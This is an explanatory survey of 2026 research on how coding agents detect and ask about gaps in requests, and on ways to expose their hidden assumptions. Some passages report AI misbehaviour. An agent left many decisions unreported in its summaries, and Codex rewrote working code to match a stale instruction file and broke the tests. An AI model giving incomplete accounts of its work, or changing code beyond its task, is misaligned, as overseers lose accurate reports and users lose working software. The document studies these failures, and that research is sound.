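### Gaps that nobody could guess

The annotators of HiL-Bench excluded every gap that an agent could look up or guess, including those with a conventional answer such as port 8080. An agent therefore gains nothing on the benchmark from good guesses, though in everyday work they settle many gaps without causing problems. The scores measure how well models recognize the gaps they must ask about, but not how often the choices they make without asking are wrong in ordinary use.

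The share of solved tasks also understates how well the models ask, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. If an agent has an 80% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it finds all the gaps in a four-gap task in only 41% (0.8⁴) of its attempts. Recall is a better measure of how much a model notices.

The simulated human is stricter than most colleagues. It gives vague questions the same reply as useless ones, whereas a real manager who heard a vague question about the report would probably ask what the agent meant or mention the refunds unprompted. The simulated human also rejected about 9% of the questions that human annotators considered relevant.

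Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so the benchmark can't test whether a model recognizes a complete request and carries it out without asking questions.

### Rewarding good questions

Most tests of coding ability give a model no credit for asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded questions directly when they trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They trained it on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 others. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, the fraction of the gaps it had found was added to its score.

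In a task with four gaps, a successful question therefore added 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a useless one subtracted 0.1. A question raised the score on average if its chance of targeting a gap was above about 15%.

After training, the model's precision and recall both rose on the held-out tasks, and it solved more of them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting what it cannot resolve. But it may partly have learned patterns specific to the benchmark. Both domains use the same tool, the same three kinds of gap and three to five gaps per task, so a model that learned to expect a few gaps in every task would do better in both. The test sets are also small, with thirty tasks per domain.

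Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, for a narrower job. It reads a problem report for a software project and asks a simulated user questions about it. A separate coding agent then uses the answers to write the code. The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 reports from SWE-bench Verified after removing some of the information.

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Questions per report |
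|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI solved about as many problems as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It solved three more of the 250 reports, but that difference could easily be chance.

The training reward was the average of four scores for each set of questions:

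1. the share of questions that the report had not already answered;
2. the share that were neither generic nor repetitive;
3. the share whose answers were in the full report, as a stand-in for what a user would know; and
4. how much the kind of information asked for tends to help a coding agent.

A set that scored too low on one of these received no reward, and the later scores were not calculated. The researchers set the weights for the fourth score by comparing how often an agent solved 700 reports with different details missing. Error messages seemed to matter most, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the details firmly. CLARITI then asked about errors in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

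One bug report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, a short example and the software versions. Among other things, GPT-5 asked whether the gaps in an intermediate file were explicit spaces or "TeX glue" (stretchable space that the typesetting program inserts), which few people who report a bug could answer.

Removing the third score from the reward cut the share of problems solved from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's input. Their measurements give this little support, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. Some of the drop in problems solved may come from variation between training runs. The 37% is itself low, and GPT-5's figure was the same, so even good questioners ask mostly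 for things that the full report does not contain, though real users may know more than they wrote down.

### Obvious gaps and small ones

In *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), models look much better at noticing gaps. *ClarEval* used GPT-4o to rewrite each of 750 short programming exercises three times, once without its goal, once without some of its conditions, and once with vague words in place of technical ones. This produced 2,250 requests, such as "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them."

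All eleven systems in the study covered between 77% and 87% of the key questions in their first reply. Over a longer exchange, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions and needed an average of 1.5 turns for each, because it tended to ask several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed 2.4 turns for each, because it asked about one detail at a time and identified the next only after getting an answer.

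These scores warrant some caution. The share of key questions covered was lower over a whole conversation than in the first reply alone, which makes little sense unless the two settings differ in other ways. Two of the paper's detailed tables also give identical numbers for different measures. The broad result is still plausible, because nobody could write a function to "process" a list without asking what to do with it. The instructions also required the models to ask about anything ambiguous rather than guess.

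The gaps in *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) are subtler. Two annotators deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems while keeping the text natural. One problem asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The model must ask one question if it finds the problem ambiguous, and otherwise write the code. It faces the same choice after each answer.

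One of the benchmark's scores, the turn-discounted key question rate, gives more credit for good questions asked early. A question about a real gap scores 1/log₂(i + 1) at turn i, which is 1 point at the first turn, 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The benchmark divides the total by the best possible score for the task. Fang and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer improved their code but hardly helped them find ambiguities, and that scores fell sharply for problems with several gaps.

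The CONTRA study used this benchmark to compare ways of deciding what to ask. With the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 asked about 15% of the gaps, and 59% of its questions were on target. With the CONTRA method, it asked about 37% of the gaps, and 50% of its questions were on target. Averaged over four models, the method raised the share of gaps asked about from 19% to 38% and the share of questions on target from 42% to 45%. Fang and colleagues ran all the models at low reasoning effort, so the models may be capable of better results.

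CONTRA first has the model search for possible questions in rounds, until two rounds in a row produce nothing new. After about four rounds, the list contains questions about most of the real gaps and many useless ones. The system removes questions that the problem already answers, and then those whose possible answers lead to programs that behave alike. At that point the list covers 50% of the gaps on average, but only 22% of its questions are about real gaps. The model then picks one question at a time, taking the earlier answers into account, and may ask at most five. This last step doubles the share of questions that are about real gaps, but some good questions never get asked.

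Finding more gaps improved the final code only slightly. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 62.5% of the incomplete problems with the standard instructions and 64.6% with CONTRA. The model must have resolved many gaps correctly without asking, or the tests did not check the missing details. A model that misses a gap in ClarifyCodeBench often passes the tests anyway, so low recall there doesn't by itself show bad judgement. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, models solve almost no tasks without asking.

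ClarifyCodeBench also includes 80 complete problems, so it can measure unnecessary questions. Fang and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B inside two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands. With Claude Code, the model asked a question on 5% of the complete problems and found 6% of the gaps in the incomplete ones. With OpenHands, it asked on 32.5% of the complete problems but found only 8% of the gaps. CONTRA asked on 5% of the complete problems and found 21% of the gaps. The agent a model runs in therefore affects how often it asks.

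The team also examined what an agent reports after it has finished. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, made 40 small changes to real Python projects and reported 70 decisions. Only two of those entries stated what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen, and what it could have chosen instead. With a CONTRA plugin that requests this information, 31 of 67 entries did, so the agent could evidently supply much of it when a tool required it. A separate review found decisions that the agent hadn't reported, which made up 116 of the 262 on the combined list. Claude Opus 5 also did the review and judged the reports, so the counts depend heavily on which decisions one model considers worth reporting.

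### Asking a client before writing the code

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on larger jobs. It adapted 100 tasks from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, using only jobs that had paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and some starting files, and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. It must then build the software without further contact. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every test.

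GPT-6 Astra solved 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. These differences could be due to chance, and GPT-6 Astra may have an advantage because it helped write the tasks and their tests. The other six models solved between 39% and 57%.

For two of the cheaper models, the researchers separated the effect of asking from the difficulty of the work:

| Model | No client to ask | Could ask the client | Had all requirements from the start |
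|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but the models still didn't ask about much of what they were missing. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 tasks when it could ask and 25 when it was given all the requirements, so the full requirements eliminated about half of its failures. Nobody ran GPT-6 Astra with the full requirements, so it isn't known how many of its 33 failures came from questions it didn't ask.

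When the agents stopped asking, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model, but the finished software met 78% to 89% of all the requirements. The agents must have worked out many of the requirements that weren't fully explained from the files, from partial answers or by guessing well. Even with no client to ask, GPT-5.6 Luna's software met 37.5% of the requirements, though it rarely met all of them in the same task.

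The agents had instructions to look for unclear decisions and ask about them, so these results show what models do when prompted to ask. The simulated client also made mistakes, probably different from the ones real clients make. A second model reviewed its replies to 4,418 questions and sent 561 back for changes. About 300 of those 561 drafts were wrong, which is nearly 7% of all replies, not counting any errors the reviewer missed.

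The two cheaper models did worse when they could keep asking questions while they wrote the code. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. They also gave worse answers when the researchers quizzed them on the requirements. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. This fits Laban and colleagues' finding that models hold on to an early attempt after the user has corrected it.

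Results from a similar test agree. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 coding tasks in which a simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the work and adds requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks with full instructions and 27% with gradual ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%. When another model labelled the causes of 287 failures, about a third of the labels were for requirements the user had mentioned and the agent had forgotten or ignored. Only 14% were for misunderstandings and bad assumptions, and 12% were for requirements the simulated user never mentioned.

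Agents in SWE-Clar had to hold off writing code while they asked questions, but they could read the files before and between those questions. This result is therefore compatible with HiL-Bench, where Claude found few gaps until it started exploring. Together, the results favour an agent that explores the system, asks its questions, and then starts to build. For the sales report, it would open the database, see the UTC times and the table of refunds, and ask about both before writing the function.

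### What deployed agents ask about

All of these tests use simulated people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real use of Claude Code, with data from late 2025 and early 2026. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

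Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for a large sample of these stops. In 35%, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches. It asked for diagnostic information or test results in 21%, clarification of a vague or incomplete request in 13%, a password or other access in 12%, and approval before acting in 11%. Only the 13% clearly involve gaps in the user's request, although many of the choices between approaches probably do too.

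New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of these interruptions were presumably about gaps that Claude had filled wrongly or had not noticed.

The study shows that a deployed agent asks questions, and asks more of them when the work is harder. It can't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges, and Claude's planning mode may account for some of the questions. Nobody knows how many gaps these sessions contained, so nobody can calculate what share of them Claude asked about. If Claude used UTC days in a daily sales report without asking which time zone to use, and nobody objected, the session would look like a success.

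### Inability, habit and judgement

An inability to detect gaps is a poor explanation for these results. When told to look for gaps, the systems in ClarEval found most of the obvious ones, and CONTRA found most of the subtle ones by searching repeatedly. In HiL-Bench, rewarding good questions raised both precision and recall, and CLARITI learned to do as much with three questions as GPT-5 did with five.

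But a habit of not mentioning gaps doesn't fully explain these failures either, because much of the problem remains even with clear instructions to ask. ClarifyCodeBench instructs the model to ask whenever a problem is ambiguous, and GPT-5.5 still treated most of the gaps as settled. The agents in SWE-Clar were told to ask and had a patient client, but they stopped with around half of the missing requirements not fully explained.

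Much of the difficulty seems to lie in deciding which gaps to ask about. A model made to list many questions can produce the right one, but it is poor at telling which are still open and would change the result. Nearly four-fifths of CONTRA's list was still useless after two rounds of filtering. If the shop's manager asked a model for everything unclear about "total sales per day", the list would quite likely include time zones and refunds, along with a dozen questions about currency symbols and column order. Left to decide whether to ask anything, the same model might judge the request clear enough and write the function.

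Models miss some gaps because they have not yet seen the fact that would raise the question. The clearest case is Claude's recall of 11% without access to the databases, and telling it to ask more questions would not have helped much. With access, Claude's recall rose to 61%, but GPT-5.4 reached only 23%. Exploring the system can reveal a gap, but the model still has to recognize it. GPT-5.5 reached 52% on the same tasks, so the ability to recognize gaps can improve quickly.

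## Ways to expose or check assumptions

A team can check a model's assumptions even if the model doesn't ask about them. The team can have the model list its assumptions, write facts about the system where the agent will read them, use a tool that requires an explicit decision, send the code to a second model for review, or prove that the code meets a specification. Any of these might help if the missing information is in the repository, but if only a person knows it, the method has to get it from that person.

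### Listing assumptions beside the code

AssumptionMiner, the tool that Wu built around the definition of an implicit assumption, examines code that a model has already written:

1. A language model reads the request and the code, and lists every design decision that the request did not require. For each decision it gives a category, a severity and at least one realistic alternative.
2. The tool links each decision to lines of code. It searches for words from the description in the kinds of statement where such decisions usually appear, then narrows the match to the smallest piece of code that fits.
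3. The developer reads the list beside the code and changes any decision that is wrong.
4. The model rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side.

For the daily-sales function, the list might include "days run from midnight to midnight UTC", with local time as the alternative and a link to the line that calls `.date()`. The manager could correct that assumption without reading any Python, even if no file mentions New York. But the method exposes only the assumptions that the model lists.

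Wu scored the lists against the benchmark's reference assumptions using F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 under a generous rule, which only required an entry to match the category of a reference assumption for the same task. For example, in the exercise about two numbers that add up to a target, the code returns an empty list if no pair exists. A model that listed "raises an error if no pair exists" would describe the code incorrectly but still get credit, because both statements concern error policy.

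The score fell to 0.66 under a stricter rule that also required the description to be close in meaning to the reference. The number of entries did not change, so the two scores imply that about 105 of the 557 matches had the right category but did not clearly name the right decision. The stricter score is rough because a program judged closeness in meaning, and it agreed with a person on only 24 of 30 sample pairs. A model could also lose points for a real assumption that was missing from GPT-4o's reference list.

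Some of the errors would matter to a user. One model missed the line `users = {}`, which keeps all accounts in memory, so they disappear when the program stops. Another listed a one-hour expiry for login tokens although the code had none, and a developer who believed that entry would be worse off than one with no list.

Models may find decisions more easily in finished code than in a request. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, Wu's method of listing the decisions in finished code scored 0.59, while asking a model what it would want to know before coding scored 0.37. The comparison favours Wu's method, because the score counts only decisions that the code contains.

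Rewriting only the linked lines changed less of the program than asking the model to edit the whole function, but only 83% of the results compiled, compared with 100% for whole-function edits. Most failures occurred because one decision affected code linked to another decision. For example, the tool could replace MD5 with bcrypt without updating the lines that reject a wrong password. For now, a developer would do better to use the list and then request a whole-function edit. Wu did not run functional tests on the revised code or measure whether developers who had the list caught more mistakes.

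### Writing facts where the agent will read them

Many projects have a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of every session. The shop's file could include "The database stores times in UTC. Reports use New York days." *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that the median file in open-source projects was 818 words long. Nearly all of the files contained at least one rule, and 86% contained some knowledge about the project.

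Tests of whether these files help agents finish tasks have mostly found little effect. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written context files. The files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Model-written files made results slightly worse, which could also be chance. The agents did follow the instructions. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Overviews of the repository did not help them find the relevant code any sooner.

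However, this experiment provides little evidence about whether a file can fill gaps in an agent's instructions. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so the researchers had a model rewrite them with precise specifications. An agent that already has these details in its instructions gains nothing from reading them again in another file.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used developers' descriptions of their own changes and also found no effect. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 attempts without a context file and 25 of 45 with one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 30 of 51 without one and 29 of 51 with one. The attempts that nearly passed had mostly failed through poor implementation, such as a bug in an otherwise complete optimization, which no fact in the file would have prevented. But with 17 tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting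 even a 30-point improvement.

Both studies judged the code only by functional tests. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also checked whether code followed the project's own rules. In one of their tasks, an agent extended a function in Jinja, a library that fills in templates for web pages. The patch passed all 171 functional checks but left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contributor guide requires. In another, an agent added a new way to split text in Tiktoken, which converts text into tokens. The existing code repairs malformed characters before the conversion, and a comment explains why. The new code skipped the repair and still passed all 18 checks.

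Their tool, RepoNorm, looks for such rules before anyone assigns a task. It takes rules from the project's documents and infers others from the code, then searches for counterexamples. In Jinja, it might find that several functions return a special "undefined" value for empty input, and propose this as a rule for every function that reduces a list to one value. But `sum` returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns empty text. RepoNorm would therefore limit the rule to functions that pick one item from the list, such as `first` and `max`.

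With these rules available, three models followed more of the norms that the task description had left out, a relative increase of 11% to 18%. General documentation about the repository helped less, which agrees with Gloaguen and colleagues' result for overviews. About one in seven of the rules the researchers sampled was wrong, so someone should check the rules before an agent follows them.

A fact also has to be in a file that the agent will read. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents in only 3.5% of runs opened rule files that their software had not loaded automatically. If the shop's rule about New York time is only in a contributor guide that the software does not load, the agent will probably never see it.

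### When the file is out of date

A context file can also introduce a false assumption. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project. They followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

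Xu and Wu attribute this to the way agents receive information. The file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code reaches it as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. As a side effect, the model gives an outdated sentence in the file more authority than the code it once described. Using the wrong time zone produces no error message. Errors about paths and commands do produce one, and they do less harm because the agent sees it and recovers, according to *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026).

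The researchers then added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever the code and the documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%, and the agent didn't rewrite anyone's working code. But in all 40 projects the file was the outdated source. Suppose instead that the shop's file correctly specifies days in New York time and an old report still uses UTC. An agent with the extra sentence would probably copy the old report's mistake. Reporting inconsistencies avoids this problem because it leaves the decision to someone who knows which source is right.

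A context file can supply a fact that only a person knows, such as the bar's 4 a.m. closing time, but only after someone has written it down, which tends to happen late. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) describes earlier research in which developers said they changed their rule files mainly to correct an AI's errors.

### Making a machine insist on a decision

A programmer can write the function so that nobody can use it without making the choice. Here is the daily-sales function with the time zone as a required argument:

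```python
def sales_per_day(orders: list[Order], *, tz: ZoneInfo):
    totals: dict[date, int] = {}
    for order in orders:
        if order.created_at.tzinfo is None:
            raise ValueError("created_at has no time zone")
        day = order.created_at.astimezone(tz).date()
        totals[day] = totals.get(day, 0) + order.cents
    return totals
```

The star in the first line means that the caller has to name the argument:

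```python
sales_per_day(orders, tz=ZoneInfo("America/New_York"))
```

Now the order from 21:30 on 31 March counts towards 31 March. A call without `tz` stops with an error, and a type checker reports it before the program runs. The original test no longer works either. Once somebody adds New York time to it, the function returns a single total of 2,500 cents for 31 March, so the mistaken expectation of 500 cents on 1 April fails and whoever repairs the test has to think about the date.

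The two lines about `tzinfo` enforce a precondition. If a stored time doesn't include its zone, Python's `astimezone` treats it as the local time of whatever computer runs the program. Without the check, the new version would have replaced one implicit assumption with another.

The required argument makes the caller choose a time zone but doesn't show which one is right. A coding agent that calls the function may write `tz=ZoneInfo("UTC")` to make the error go away. A reviewer can at least see that choice in the calling code, whereas the original version hid it in the behaviour of `.date()`. A default value, such as `tz=ZoneInfo("UTC")` in the first line of the function, would hide it again. The argument also covers only the choice that its author thought of. The bar can select its time zone but still can't specify that its day ends at 4 a.m.

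Teams can also enforce rules they have already written. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that turns the sentences in a context file into automatic checks. It first uses the headings to work out where each rule applies, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't affect the rest of the project. A language model then writes a check that suits the rule:

- For rules about commands, the check intercepts what the agent types. The context file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids `npm run compile`, so ContextCov blocks that command and shows the agent the rule.
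- For rules about style, the check searches the structure of the code for forbidden patterns.
- For rules about architecture, the check examines where files are and which files import which.
- If a rule depends on what the code is for, such as a ban on using another component's stored settings, a language model judges the change and issues only a warning.

On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, agents complied with 88% of the rules when ContextCov enforced them and 67% when they only had the written rules. For the shop, a check could report any code that takes the date of a stored time without converting it first. The Patchwork detectors check conditions that hold in almost every project, such as declaring each setting that the code reads, and need no written rule.

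Sharma limits ContextCov to rules clear enough to check, because an ambiguous or missing rule needs more information from its author. If a shop's manager had never mentioned New York time, ContextCov would have no rule about it to enforce.

### Asking another model to review the code

Review by a second model may expose assumptions in the first model's code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this on 90 patches that agents had written for Django and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Stronger tests, followed by a check of every label, showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Each model had the original problem report and the repository, and could write and run its own tests.

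| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

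If one incoming patch in six is wrong, as the stronger tests suggest for Django, about 83% of patches are correct without review. Of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort, 91% are correct. That is a useful improvement for 12 cents a patch, but even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer identified the defect that made it wrong in the comments. In another 146 reviews, the reviewer identified the defect and rejected the patch. A team that looks only at the verdicts therefore misses the defects identified in those 111 reviews. Reading the comments on accepted patches would help the team find more of these defects, but it takes a person's time, and some concerns in the comments turn out not to matter.

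One reason a reviewing model accepts a defect may be that the request didn't rule it out. A model that examined the 55 wrong patches judged that the problem report clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases. In 32 cases it did not, and most of the others were unclear. Opus at high effort accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. Shen and colleagues regard these judgements as exploratory because no person checked them, but they fit what one would expect. The reviewer works from the same report as the agent that wrote the patch, so it can find a fact in the repository that the first agent overlooked, but it has no more information about what the user wanted. If it reviewed the daily-sales function, it might well comment that days follow UTC, then accept the code because the manager never said otherwise.

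A reviewer can do much better when it only has to check a program and its proof against a stated task than when it has to guess what the task included, as Shen and colleagues' reviewers often did. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 pairs of programs, each with a specification and a proof. One version in each pair was sound and the other had a planted defect, such as an extra rule that let the proof assert the right result without checking a faulty piece of code. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 76%, and planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones.

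The same researchers used their experience of failed proofs to write procedures for agents, which cover questions such as whether a specification includes all the intended inputs. They tested part of this guidance by having two models write specifications for 31 programs. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 19 with the guidance and 15 with general advice of the same length, while a DeepSeek model succeeded on 16 with the guidance and 18 with the general advice. Neither difference is large enough to show that the guidance helped or hurt.

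### Proving that code meets its specification

All 24 programs in that audit had valid proofs, including the 12 defective ones. A model that writes both the code and the specification can repeat the same assumption in each, and the proof will still succeed.

Zhai and colleagues give several examples of valid proofs that don't establish what was intended. Models had to specify a loop that adds up numbers, and some restricted the input to zero or less. The loop then never runs, so the proof would succeed even if the addition were wrong. In another example, a function splits text into words at whitespace. The proof was valid, but the function's specification recognized only four whitespace characters, while Python recognizes 29. A reviewer could find that mistake by comparing the specification's definition of whitespace with Python's.

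A program can pass a verifier because its specification is trivial, which *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls "vacuous verification". The researchers gave seven open models 11 programming problems in ordinary English and asked for verified programs in Dafny. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced code that passed the verifier for ten of them. Passing didn't prove that the programs solved the problems, so the researchers also used tests from a competitive programming website.

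In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that getting the specification right is the harder task. Intent formalization is Lahiri's term for translating what a user wants into something a machine can check. For example, a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. A programmer could write an exact specification for either result and prove that a program meets it, but only the user can say which specification is right.

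A computer can still find some bad specifications by itself. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It said that the result contains no repeats and that, for every x:

x is in the result ⇒ x is in both lists

Expert reviewers had rated this specification as strong, but an empty result always satisfies it. The arrow has to point both ways:

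x is in the result ⇔ x is in both lists

An automated check can detect an incomplete specification by changing a correct answer to a wrong one and seeing whether the specification rejects it. For example, if the task is to find the elements shared by [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct answer is [2, 3]. A specification that also accepts the empty list is incomplete.

The check must start from correct answers. If it started from the original test of the daily-sales function, a specification that used UTC days would pass.

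A person eventually has to check the assumptions, and Lahiri wants each check to be as informative as possible. TiCoder writes several programs for a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and shows the user one of these inputs with a proposed output. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and the system discards the programs that don't fit the answer. For the shop, it could show an order placed at 21:30 on 31 March and ask whether the sale belongs to 1 April. A manager could answer immediately without knowing what UTC is. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged 84% of the generated code correctly with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

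TiCoder chooses its examples much as ClarifyGPT does, so it too would never ask about the late order if every program used UTC days. Lahiri also notes that most of the evidence comes from small, self-contained functions. It is less clear how to specify a change to a large program that already has data, users and unwritten rules.

### What each method reaches and what it costs

| Method | If the answer is in the repository | If only a person knows the answer | Human attention |
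|---|---|---|---|
| List of assumptions | exposes the choice if the model lists it | exposes the choice if the model lists it | reading a list after each change |
| Context file | supplies the answer if somebody has copied it there | supplies it after a person has written it down | writing it once and keeping it current |
| Required argument or check | forces a choice or enforces a rule | forces a choice, but the caller can guess | designing it once, then a decision for each new caller |
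| Review by another model | can find the conflict | can raise the question but not settle it | reading verdicts and, ideally, comments |
| Formal proof | finds code that breaks the specification | helps only if a person has approved the specification | reading the specification closely |

For the New York shop, the required argument probably gives the most protection for the least attention. The programmer designs it once, and each new report then needs one decision that takes a few seconds. But this works only for a choice that somebody has already recognized as important. Someone has to check a list after every change, but it may reveal a choice that nobody had considered. Once the manager has corrected the entry about UTC, a programmer can put New York time in the context file and make the time zone a required argument, so the manager never has to look for that mistake again.

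Combining several methods catches fewer wrong assumptions than their separate success rates suggest if the methods tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a list of assumptions and a review each miss 40% of the wrong ones. If their misses were independent, only 16% would get past both. But if the model that wrote the code never considers that a bar's business day could end at 4 a.m., a similar model may leave the midnight cutoff off the list, accept it in review and write it into the specification. The bar's staff would notice the error as soon as they compared the program's report with the night's takings.
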